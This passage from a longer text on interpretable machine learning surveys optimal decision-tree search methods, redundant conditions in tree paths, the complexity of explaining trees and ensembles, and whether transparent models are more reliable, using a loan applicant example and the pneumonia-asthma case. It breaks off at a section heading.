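The job question removes 20 errors, so its extra leaf is worth adding only if λ, the penalty per leaf, is below 0.02. Without that question, Rosa would be among the 300 lower-income applicants with no missed payments, two-thirds of whom repaid, and the lender would approve her. Cross-validation can suggest a value for λ, or the lender can choose one based on how long a tree it wants its staff to read. Even if Rosa reads the whole finished tree, she can't learn from it that a slightly higher penalty would have got her the loan.

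A tree is optimal if a program has proved that no other tree it was allowed to consider scores better on the training data. Because the score is explicit, the lender can change it, for example by counting a bad loan as worse than a wrong refusal, or by adding a fairness constraint. A greedy program needs a new splitting measure for each such goal, and van der Linden and colleagues note that people have had limited success in finding good ones. In their test on 109 data sets, optimal trees showed the opposite pattern to greedy trees. Optimal trees that minimised errors directly were significantly more accurate on new cases than those that minimised Gini impurity or entropy. This suggests that greedy programs need a curved measure only because they look one step ahead.

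### Why the best tree is hard to find

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. If a method could always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a large family of other problems could also be solved in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do that for any of them.

Finding the smallest tree is hard even when good payers answer no to every available question and each bad payer answers yes to at least one. To classify everyone correctly, the tree must include enough questions that every bad payer answers yes to at least one of them. The smallest tree therefore uses the smallest set of questions that identifies all the bad payers. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Repeatedly choosing the question that identifies the most remaining bad payers is quick, but it can use more questions than necessary.

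The number of possible trees also grows very quickly as leaves are added. Xu and colleagues show that a tree with up to L leaves can divide n cases with d numerical features in at most (dn)^L ways. For 1,000 applicants and ten features, that limit is 10^16 for four leaves and 10^40 for ten.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that solvers now routinely handle large instances of many NP-hard problems, which they credit to decades of small improvements and faster computers. Limiting a tree's depth also makes exact search more manageable. According to Babbar and colleagues, searching over k yes–no features to depth d involves roughly (2k)^d subproblems in the worst case. With 100 features, this gives 1.6 billion at depth four and 320 billion at depth five, because each further level multiplies that number by 200.

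### How exact methods search

The fastest exact methods use dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. The best tree for any group of applicants is either a single leaf or a question followed by the best tree for each of the two resulting groups. Let V(S, d) be the lowest possible score for a group S when each path may contain at most d more questions. Then

V(S, d) = the smaller of λ + errors(S) / n and the lowest value, over all questions, of V(S_yes, d − 1) + V(S_no, d − 1)

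where errors(S) is the number of people in the minority at S, and V(S, 0) is the value of a leaf. Take the 300 lower-income applicants with no missed payments. At λ = 0.01, a single leaf costs 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The job question gives two leaves that cost 0.04 and 0.06, a total of 0.10, so the question stays. At λ = 0.03 the figures are 0.13 and 0.14, so it goes.

The best tree for one group doesn't depend on the tree for the other, so the program can find each tree separately and store it. If splitting first on income or first on missed payments leads to the same 300 applicants, the program needs to find their best tree only once. GOSDT, the program of Lin and colleagues, identifies a group by the people in it instead of by the answers that led there, so two quite different series of questions can share a stored tree if they leave the same people.

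Branch and bound saves more work by ruling out whole families of trees without examining them. At λ = 0.01 the lender's tree scores 0.23, so no tree with 23 or more leaves can beat it, even with no errors. Similar reasoning applies inside a tree. A leaf adds λ plus its share of errors to the score, and splitting it adds at least 2λ because there are then at least two leaves. If the leaf's share of errors is no more than λ, splitting it cannot lower the score. At λ = 0.03 this rules out splitting the leaf of 180 applicants, which has 30 errors, so the program doesn't need to try any questions on it.

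For each candidate question, the program keeps a lower bound on the score that any tree starting with that question could reach. It drops the question once the bound is no better than the score of a tree it has already found. When the lowest remaining bound equals the best score so far, the program has proved that the tree with that score is optimal. If the lender stops the search before then, GOSDT reports the gap between the lowest bound and the best score, which is the most that any other tree could improve on the best one found.

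Integer programming instead expresses the problem as a list of variables and constraints for a general-purpose solver. Vidal and Ferry describe a version by Aghaei and colleagues for trees of fixed depth. Some variables, each 0 or 1, record the question at each node and the prediction at each leaf, while others trace each applicant's route. An applicant can take a branch only if it matches their answer, and can leave the tree only through a leaf that predicts their true outcome. The solver maximises the number of applicants who leave the tree, which is the number of correct predictions. At depth three this takes 23 route variables per applicant, or 23,000 for the lender's data, and at depth four it takes 47,000. A new requirement can often be added as another constraint, but the program grows with every record, whereas the computation needed for dynamic programming depends mainly on the number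 of features.

### From hundreds of cases to a hundred thousand

Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal Classification Trees*, tested an integer program for learning trees on 53 data sets and found it practical for thousands of cases. They reported that its trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new cases. Van der Linden and colleagues later pointed out that this advantage held only when both methods had the same depth limit. CART trees of up to depth ten were very slightly better than the optimal method's trees of depth four. On the larger problems, the solver had not reached a proven optimum.

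The leading methods then came to use dynamic programming with bounds. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) introduced OSDT, the first practical method for finding the optimal balance between accuracy and number of leaves. An earlier exact method, BinOCT, always built complete trees of a given depth and often included useless questions. OSDT cannot produce two neighbouring leaves with the same prediction, because merging them would lower the penalty by λ without adding errors. GOSDT followed in 2020 and handled tens of thousands of cases, though it worked best with a small or medium number of features. *MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and Hebrard, 2020) reached a similar scale and reported run times several orders of magnitude shorter than those of earlier exact methods. Even so, *Interpretable Machine Learning* described the state of the art in 2021 as solving problems with thousands of cases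 and tens of yes–no features within about ten minutes.

Numerical features are difficult because most of these methods accept only yes–no features. Income has to become a series of questions such as "above 20,000?" and "above 21,000?", and including every possible threshold makes the search enormous. One popular shortcut leaves out any threshold that falls between two neighbouring applicants with the same outcome. This is harmless for a single question, but Lin and colleagues constructed data on which it lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. A program can therefore prove that a tree is optimal for the shortened list of questions even though a better tree exists for the original data.

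*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) made GOSDT faster by using a black-box ensemble of many small trees to guess which thresholds are useful and how accurate a good tree could be. The ensemble plays no part in the final tree's predictions, so the tree is as readable as any other. On two data sets, one on re-arrest and one on credit, the method performed about as well on new cases as a commercial version of Bertsimas and Dunn's approach and was generally faster.

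SPLIT, the 2025 method of Babbar and colleagues, gives up part of the guarantee. They found that in large collections of near-optimal trees, the questions near the leaves were usually the ones a greedy program would have chosen, but those near the root often were not. SPLIT therefore searches all combinations for the first few levels (two in a tree of depth five), assuming that greedy choices will complete the tree, and then improves the lower branches. On a data set about bicycle hire in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar scores on new cases. A simpler variant usually took about one second. SPLIT saves no time on very small trees, which GOSDT already finds in about a second.

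*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) reduces the number of records instead. If a tree may use only the lender's three yes–no questions, the 1,000 applicants have at most eight combinations of answers and two outcomes, so 16 weighted records can replace them without changing the best tree. On five data sets, merging duplicates made an existing exact program up to 121 times faster. A second version repeatedly changes its short list of candidate features. It certifies that each tree is optimal for the current list, but a better tree may use a feature that was never on the list.

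### What the extra search gains

Van der Linden and colleagues made the largest comparison of the two approaches. They used data sets with between 250 and 100,000 cases and at most 50 features, and tuned the size of both kinds of tree. On average, optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on new cases. Babbar and colleagues report that earlier studies found an average difference in accuracy of 1 to 2 percentage points, with gaps of up to 10 points on some data sets. For the lender, a gain of one point would mean ten more correct decisions per thousand applicants.

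Van der Linden and colleagues found that the advantage of optimal trees over greedy ones does not disappear as data accumulate, although a 2023 survey had suggested it would. With a fixed depth limit, greedy methods failed to find the best tree however many cases they had. Without a limit, greedy trees matched or exceeded the accuracy of optimal ones but remained larger. If the lender cares only about accuracy, it has little reason to run an exact search, which is more useful when people have to read the tree.

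Overfitting is a more serious worry, because a program that searches every tree has more chances to find one that fits the training data by accident. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still calls this a common problem with optimal trees and cites a 2021 comparison in which CART often did better. In that comparison, however, greedy trees could grow to depth 30, while the penalty on GOSDT was so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set. Trees that small are more likely to underfit, or miss real patterns, than to overfit. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were less prone to overfitting than greedy ones when tree size was properly tuned, on both real data and simulated data with noise. Without that tuning, their optimal trees were clearly worse.

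### Guarantees for new cases

A proof of optimality covers only the training data, but statistical theory can connect it to new cases. Xu and colleagues prove such a result for trees that predict a number, such as the amount a borrower will repay. Define excess error as the amount by which a model's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction rule. With high probability, an optimal tree with up to L leaves satisfies

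excess error ≤ constant × (A + C × L × log(nd) / n)

where A is the excess error of the best tree of that size, C is another constant, n is the number of training cases and d the number of features. More leaves make A smaller, because a larger tree can fit finer patterns, but they increase the second term in proportion. For four leaves, ten features and 1,000 cases, L × log(nd) / n is about 0.037. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.005. The constants are unknown, so these figures show how the risk changes with size and data, not how large it is.

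If someone already knew the best way to divide the cases and only had to fill in the predictions, the second term would be roughly proportional to L / n. Searching through the many possible trees therefore adds only a logarithmic factor. The theorem makes no assumption about how the features relate to each other, but like a test on held-out records, it holds only if new cases come from the same population as the training data.

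For yes–no predictions, Xu and colleagues find that a fixed penalty per leaf is not always right. They get their best guarantees with a penalty of λ × (number of leaves)^θ, where θ depends on how many cases are close to fifty-fifty between yes and no. They suggest that this may be why many programs set a maximum size instead of penalizing each leaf.

Comparable results for greedy trees are harder to obtain, since every question depends on the ones before it. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) gives the first performance guarantees for the simple greedy method when the features are statistically independent, whatever their individual distributions. Earlier theory mostly analysed algorithms very different from the ones people use. Independence is a strong assumption for a lender, though, because applicants who have held a job for years are also likely to earn more.

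### What is still out of reach

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports that exact methods are typically feasible only up to depth four on most data sets. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) finds that NP-hardness severely limits them on large data sets and more complex models. Researchers have responded with "anytime" methods, which produce a good tree early and keep improving it for as long as the user allows.

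A tree of depth four can have 16 leaves, more than any of the trees in the comprehension study by Piltaver and colleagues. Exact search therefore already covers many of the trees people can comfortably read. The main exceptions are narrow trees with a few long paths. For example, a list of nine if–then rules followed by a default has only ten leaves but a depth of nine. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou and others in which users found deep trees easier to interpret than shallow ones with the same number of leaves, so a limit on depth may exclude some of the most readable trees.

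Another way to keep a tree small is to let one question send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch, for instance applicants under 25 or over 60. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) do this in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, and in their small demonstration two such questions replaced six ordinary ones. Their later program, described in *Literati* (2026), searches for optimal trees of this type and was more accurate than other tree methods across 24 data sets. These trees have fewer questions, but each question takes longer to read, so counting leaves or questions will overstate how much easier the trees are to follow.

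A lender with thousands of possible questions will usually have to shorten the list before an exact search can finish. The resulting tree is then proven optimal only among trees that use the remaining questions. If the lender had removed the questions about savings, there could still be a smaller and more accurate tree that used them.

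## Whether the path through a tree explains its decision

People usually treat the path to a leaf as the explanation of a tree's decision. They expect this explanation to be short because a path involves only some of the features, which is a large part of why trees count as interpretable. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, argue that this belief is mistaken even for the smallest possible trees. The path to Rosa's refusal, for example, has three answers: a lower income, no missed payments and less than two years in her job. But her payment record made no difference, because the lender would also have refused someone with the same income and time in the job who had missed a payment.

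### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the model's decision whatever the other facts are, with none to spare. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation, after the "prime implicants" of logic. If a model f gives the decision f(v) for a case v, a set of features S fixes that decision when

f(x) = f(v) for every possible case x that matches v on all the features in S

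and S is a sufficient reason if no smaller set within it does the same. Rosa's sufficient reason is her lower income together with her short time in the job.

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values were different. Like a sufficient reason, it includes no unnecessary features. Rosa has two contrastive explanations, her income alone and her time in the job alone. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the decision could be reversed without changing any feature in the sufficient reason.

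Suppose Rosa applies again ten months later on the same income, and the lender approves her. Her path through the tree is now a lower income, no missed payments and two years in the job. This time her income is redundant, because applicants with no missed payments and two years in the job get the loan at any income. Someone who took the path as the explanation might think her low income had helped.

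| Path | Decision | Sufficient reason | Redundant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Approve | Higher income | None |
| Lower income, a missed payment | Refuse | Lower income, a missed payment | None |
| Lower income, no missed payment, two years or more in the job | Approve | No missed payment, two years or more in the job | Lower income |
| Lower income, no missed payment, less than two years in the job | Refuse | Lower income, less than two years in the job | No missed payment |

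Of the 1,000 past applicants, 300 followed a path with a redundant answer. The heart-attack tree in the 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues has the same shape. It immediately puts every patient with low blood pressure in the high-risk group, for which it predicts death. It also puts older patients with higher pressure and sinus tachycardia in that group. The condition on pressure is redundant on that second path, since an older patient with sinus tachycardia is in the high-risk group at any pressure. A nurse who saw only this path might conclude that higher pressure added to the danger, although in this tree low pressure does.

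### Why a better tree would not help

Even a well-constructed tree can have redundant answers in its paths. The lender's tree is as small as possible, since each of its three questions affects the decision in some cases and any tree for the same rule needs all three. Putting the job question before the one about missed payments only makes different answers redundant.

A larger tree would not remove the redundancy either. The rule has two basic reasons for approval: a higher income, or a clean record with two years in the job. Some applicants have both, but a tree sends each applicant down only one path. One path therefore needs an extra condition to exclude them, and in the lender's tree that condition is the lower income. Two separate rules, one for each reason, could overlap and would not need the extra condition.

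Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree is free of redundancy only if its decisions break down into irreducible rules that never overlap. They consider this very unlikely in practice. The tree for the lender whose borrowers repay only when their instalments match their wages meets the condition, because all four of its paths need the answers to both questions.

They also prove that the redundancy can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this rule, even an optimal one, is a chain of questions in which each "yes" leads to refusal and each "no" leads to the next question. If an applicant's only warning sign is the last one checked, the path has ten answers, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. With a hundred signs, the path would have a hundred answers, and one would still be sufficient.

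### How common redundancy is

To see how often this happens in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets. They used the commercial version of Bertsimas and Dunn's optimal trees, limited to a depth of six, and ITI, an older tree-learning program. They also checked trees that other researchers had published.

| Trees | Leaves | Paths with redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial optimal-tree program, average | varies | 32% |
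| ITI, average | varies | 47% |
| Commercial program, lending data | 23 | 73% |
| CART, Monk 2 | 16 | 62% |
| GOSDT, Monk 2 | 9 | 55% |
| OSDT, re-arrest data | 5 | 60% |
| OSDT, tic-tac-toe | 8 | 75% |
| Heart-attack tree | 4 | 50% |

The optimal tree for Monk 2 is much smaller than CART's, but almost as large a share of its paths is redundant. All two dozen example trees the researchers list from textbooks and surveys had at least one redundant path. A few of the trees they trained had no redundant paths, including the commercial program's tree for recognising handwritten digits.

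These percentages count a path as redundant even if only one of its conditions is unnecessary. In the lending tree, about a quarter of the features on the redundant paths were unnecessary. Dropping one condition out of four saves the reader little time, so the main harm in small trees is probably that readers think an irrelevant fact mattered. Redundancy is a bigger problem in deep trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)* includes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which one path has 19 conditions, at least 10 of them redundant.

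Redundancy also depends on the order of the questions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes a tree that the commercial program built from a well-known data set much like Quinlan's Saturday mornings. The tree tested humidity first, so the path for a humid, overcast day included the humidity, even though the overcast sky was still enough to guarantee the prediction.

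### Removing the redundancy

Izza and colleagues also provide an algorithm for removing unnecessary features from a path's explanation. It goes through the features on the path one at a time and lets each take any value. If the tree could then reach a different decision, the algorithm fixes the feature at its original value again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature out of the explanation.

For Rosa's original refusal, freeing her income would allow the path that approves applicants with higher incomes, so income stays in the explanation. Freeing her payment record allows no path to approval, so it drops out. Freeing her time in the job would allow the path that approves applicants with two years or more, so it also stays. The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. For the commercial program's trees, removing all the redundancy took 0.06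 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree.

The shortened reasons can also expose faults that are hard to see in the full path. The extended abstract examines a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One path to a positive diagnosis checks the patient's age, petechiae (small spots under the skin), a stiff neck, vomiting and a zone coded 0, 1 or 2, much like a normal medical examination. But the sufficient reason is only that the patient is over five and in zone 0, so the tree diagnoses everyone in that group with the disease, even those without symptoms.

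### What is left of "without extra aids"

Izza and colleagues conclude that intrinsic interpretability is a misconception and that decision trees "should be explained in practice". But they equate interpretability with short explanations, and a tree can pass Lipton's test of simulatability even if its paths contain unnecessary conditions. Rosa can follow every step to her refusal, and the three answers on her path guarantee it, so the path is a true explanation even though it is longer than necessary. A post-hoc imitation of a forest may give a short explanation that is false.

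The algorithm works on the tree itself and gives exact results, unlike the post-hoc methods that Rudin criticises. Anyone can check a sufficient reason against the tree's leaves.

The claim that trees need no second method needs to be narrower, because a single path shows how the model reached a decision but not which answers mattered. Which answers mattered depends on the leaves elsewhere in the tree. Rosa can compare four leaves by eye. In a tree with 10,000 leaves, she could still follow her own path, but she would need a program to find which answers were redundant.

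A redundant answer can still be useful. Rosa's clean record is not part of the reason she was refused, but because of it, she will get the loan if she waits ten months. An applicant with the same income and time in the job who has missed a payment would be refused for the same sufficient reason, but waiting would not help them. If the lender gave only that reason, neither applicant could tell whether waiting would help. Someone who wants to know what to do next also needs the contrastive explanation.

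Another option is to build trees whose decisions have short reasons from the start. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, 2022) presents an algorithm that considers both the size of explanations and the depth of the tree. On 20 real data sets, its trees were competitive with CART's in accuracy and allowed much simpler explanations.

### Irreducible and smallest reasons

No fact can be dropped from a sufficient reason, but another sufficient reason may be smaller. For example, suppose an applicant has a higher income, a clean record and five years in the job. Her income alone is a sufficient reason for approval, and so are her clean record and time in the job together. If a program starts from all three facts and drops her income first, it can't drop either of the other two, so it ends with two facts even though her income would have been enough.

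The applicant's path contains only her higher income, which is the smallest reason. The path is still misleading in one respect, because the lender would approve her even if she lost that income.

Finding one irreducible reason is quick in any tree, but Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest is NP-hard. They compared trees, linear models and neural networks, all with yes–no features, by how the time needed to answer questions about a decision grows with the size of the model.

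| Question about a decision | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Quick | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If only these facts are fixed, how many possible cases get approval? | Quick | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

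"Quick" means in polynomial time. The other entries are standard classes of problems with no known polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe that the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network would be hard to find even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, which supports trees' reputation. To find the smallest change that would get Rosa a loan, a program can go through the leaves where applicants are approved and count how many of her answers conflict with the path to each one. Two of those leaves are one change away.

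The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model than for a tree. In a linear model, each feature raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, so a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and take them in that order until the remaining features can't change it. A tree's features can't be ranked this way, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. Counting cases is easier in a tree, where a program can add them up leaf by leaf. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach a threshold. This can be slow, but it is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in the lender's point score.

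The comparison has little bearing on small models, since anyone can find the smallest reason in a tree with four leaves. A tree with a million leaves still counts as "quick" to query, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues accept that their measure is based on worst cases and leaves out human understanding, and they don't offer it as the definitive meaning of interpretability.

### Ensembles

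The complexity results are worse for forests than for single trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four questions are as hard for an ensemble of trees as for a neural network, and fall into the same four complexity classes. Rosa probably cares most about what she would have to change. That can be computed quickly for one tree, but the problem becomes NP-complete when the lender replaces the tree with a vote of many.

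The questions stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size, because the difficulty comes from combining the votes. If the number of trees is fixed instead, a program can answer three of the four questions in polynomial time by going through the combinations of leaves that a case could reach. The fourth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already hard for one tree, but a program can still find an irreducible reason quickly.

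Three trees with four leaves each have at most 64 combinations of leaves to check. The hundred trees in the lender's forest could have more than 10^60. The problem arises even sooner with linear models, where combining just two makes it hard to check whether a set of facts guarantees a decision.

Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes sense if a program will produce the explanations, but it is poor advice for a lender whose staff have to read the model, because a deep tree can have thousands of leaves.

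### Reasons in the model and causes in the world

A sufficient reason guarantees the model's decision, not the outcome. Rosa's clean record and two years in the job would make her approval certain, but 30 of the 180 past applicants at that leaf did not repay.

One path through the tic-tac-toe tree tests five squares. Izza and colleagues show that two of them, an X in each right-hand corner, are enough to determine the tree's prediction, even though no two squares can determine who wins the game.

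This mistake is easier to make with loans. People with two years in their job repaid more often, but the tree doesn't show that staying in a job makes anyone repay. Careful people may tend both to keep their jobs and to pay their debts. If Rosa stays another ten months to qualify, the lender's decision will change, but her chance of repaying may stay the same. To find out whether longer employment improves repayment, a lender would need other evidence, such as an experiment or a study that accounted for the other differences between the two groups.

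The Colorado judge who read Breiman's tree made this kind of unsupported inference about District N, and a shorter path would not have prevented it. A shorter path may even make the inference more tempting, because two conditions look more like a cause than six do.

### Weak leaves in accurate trees

People may also read a path as a general rule, such as "applicants like Rosa don't repay". That rule is only as accurate as the leaf, which can be much less accurate than the tree as a whole. The lender's tree classifies 81% of past applicants correctly, but only 70 of the 120 (58%) at Rosa's leaf.

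Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by its worst leaf. They define leaf accuracy as

leaf accuracy = the lowest share of correct predictions at any leaf

so the lender's tree scores 58%. On one of their data sets, a CART tree had a leaf accuracy of 57.1% on new cases, while another tree with similar overall accuracy reached 86.5%.

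The researchers built the better tree with an integer program that maximises the accuracy of the worst leaf instead of the total number of correct predictions. They limited the tree to depth four and required at least 50 training cases in each leaf. On a standard set of benchmarks, leaf accuracy on new cases was about 7 percentage points higher on average than with CART.

Some outcomes are too hard to predict for this to help much. Even the tree they built for the COMPAS re-arrest data has a leaf which predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three earlier offences will reoffend within two years. On new cases, 40% of these defendants did not reoffend, so a judge who learned this path as a rule would often be wrong about them.

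The 2023 paper called explanations from weak leaves "less valid". The published version, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2026), calls them "less useful", which is better because Rosa's path correctly describes how the lender's tree classifies her, no matter how often the tree is wrong about people at her leaf. She would also need to see the count at the leaf to know how weak the prediction is.

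Raising the accuracy of the worst leaf can reduce accuracy elsewhere. On the COMPAS data, the tree was right in under 65% of cases, about two percentage points below CART. Nemecek and colleagues recover the loss by attaching a black-box model to each leaf to make the final prediction for the people sorted into it. On average, the combined model comes within about one percentage point of a leading black-box model. But the readable tree disagrees with the attached models in 37.7% of cases, and in those cases its path no longer explains the decision.

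## The argument that a transparent model is a more reliable one

Rosa might read the lender's tree to find out how to get a loan. The lender has a different reason to read it, which is to judge whether the tree will keep making good decisions. People who recommend readable models for this purpose rarely set out the whole argument, but it appears to need four premises:

1. A model's accuracy on test cases leaves out things that matter when people use it.
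2. A readable model shows defects that the tests miss.
3. The people who read the model notice those defects.
4. They then repair the model, or stop using it.

If all four claims are true, transparent models should tend to be safer and more reliable than black boxes. If any of them is false, a model might still go wrong as often as before, even if people could read all of it.

In this argument, transparency is evidence about reliability and a means of improving it. A stronger claim is that transparency is part of reliability, so that a black box cannot be fully reliable however well it performs. The lender's tree counts against that claim. Its secret and published versions make the same decisions, and therefore the same mistakes, so they are equally reliable if reliability means performing as intended. They differ only in how much an outsider can find out about them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017),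 in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly treat interpretability as a way to confirm that a system has other desirable properties, including reliability.

The stronger claim probably appeals to people partly because they confuse readability with small size. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the facts that the COMPAS risk score needs, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 entries per form, the share is 73%, compared with 3% for the lender's three entries. Small models are more dependable in this respect, whether they are published or secret.

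The stronger claim is more plausible if "the system" includes the lender's staff, because loan officers who understand the tree may overrule it when it is wrong. The tree's readability would then affect the final decisions. Experiments can test whether loan officers do this in practice.

### What a test score leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness. A lender with few records is uncertain about the repayment rate at a leaf, but it can calculate how uncertain it is. A problem is incomplete when its formal statement leaves out something that matters, and no calculation on the data will show how much harm the omission does. One of their examples is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment. They add that for complex tasks nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail,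 so testing them all is impossible.

Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score does not match the real consequences of using it. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive staff and to be ethical and lawful, but only productivity is at all easy to turn into a number for the model to maximise.

Lipton gives another example from credit scoring. People can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. This raises their score without making them any more likely to repay, and if enough people do it, a model that did well on old records will do worse on new ones. The example also counts against publishing models, because applicants can game a rule more easily when they know it. If the lender advertised its income threshold, some people might work overtime just before applying. However,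 the four premises require only that the lender's own staff or an auditor read the tree.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it matters more for some systems than for others. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance do not need explanations, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use for long enough to trust it. On this view, people need readable models when they cannot specify or test what they want well enough. High stakes alone do not create that need, since collision avoidance is as high-stakes as any medical decision.

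### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known evidence that readable models reveal hidden defects comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

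The researchers also tried a program that learned if–then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients could have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

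Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. The rule correctly described what happened to asthma patients under existing practice. Lipton therefore treats the case as a failure to transfer between settings, because once hospitals use the model to decide on treatment, the treatment changes and the predictions no longer hold.

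The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look low-risk in the data. Because the researchers could not check the networks for such patterns, they chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which they could easily change to zero or to a positive number.

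Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model with a graph for each feature and ten more for pairs of features. Its AUC on new cases was 0.858, slightly above a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

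The graph for heart rate showed a different kind of fault. It was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. The graph for age showed a jump in risk at about 86, which might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently or might be an accident of the model. It would take more data to tell which.

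This is strong evidence for the second premise, but there are complications. The researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rules, not by examining the neural networks they were worried about. A lender could likewise study its data with a small tree and make decisions with a forest, although it would not know what else the forest had learned. Readable models can also miss defects. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, explains that the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody knew of those problems until the additive model showed them. Shorter models can show fewer such patterns.

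Readers also need knowledge that the model does not contain. Suppose the lender's staff used to ask higher-income applicants with missed payments for a guarantor, someone who would repay the loan if they did not. Most of these loans were repaid, and held-out records confirm that approving them was right. If the lender now approves such applicants automatically and stops asking for guarantors, more of them may default. A reader could see from the tree that it approves people with missed payments, but would have to know about the guarantors to understand why the old records were misleading.

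### Checking every leaf

A lender can check a decision tree exhaustively for a particular fault. If the lender decides that no applicant with a missed payment should get a loan automatically, it can go through every leaf and look for any that would approve such an applicant.

| Leaf | Could the applicant have missed a payment? | Decision | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Yes, because the path doesn't ask | Approve | Yes |
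| Lower income, a missed payment | Yes | Refuse | No |
| Lower income, no missed payment, two years or more in the job | No | Approve | No |
| Lower income, no missed payment, less than two years in the job | No | Refuse | No |

Only the leaf for higher incomes breaks the rule. Every possible applicant, even of a kind the lender has never seen, ends at one of these four leaves, so the list proves that there are no other violations. A test on past applicants could miss the fault if none of the higher earners in the sample had missed a payment.

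A program can do the same for a large tree. For each leaf, it collects the conditions on the path and checks whether anyone with the forbidden property could meet them all. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the paths, so checking a tree with 10,000 leaves is practical. A forest is much harder to check because its decisions depend on combinations of leaves. Some methods avoid listing every combination, but they aren't guaranteed to finish quickly.

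In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played a toy version of the video game Pong, and then proved that the tree would never lose. The proof relied on the tree's simple structure and didn't require anyone to be able to read the tree. A tree can therefore be easy to verify even if it is far too big for a person to understand.

Exhaustive checking deals with part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's worry about testing, because a tree's leaves cover every possible input. But somebody still has to think of the rule to check. If nobody at the lender had worried about missed payments, the program would have had no rule to check. In the pneumonia project, people discovered the asthma problem by reading rules they had not known to ask about, which a checking program could not have done.

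### Whether readers notice the defects

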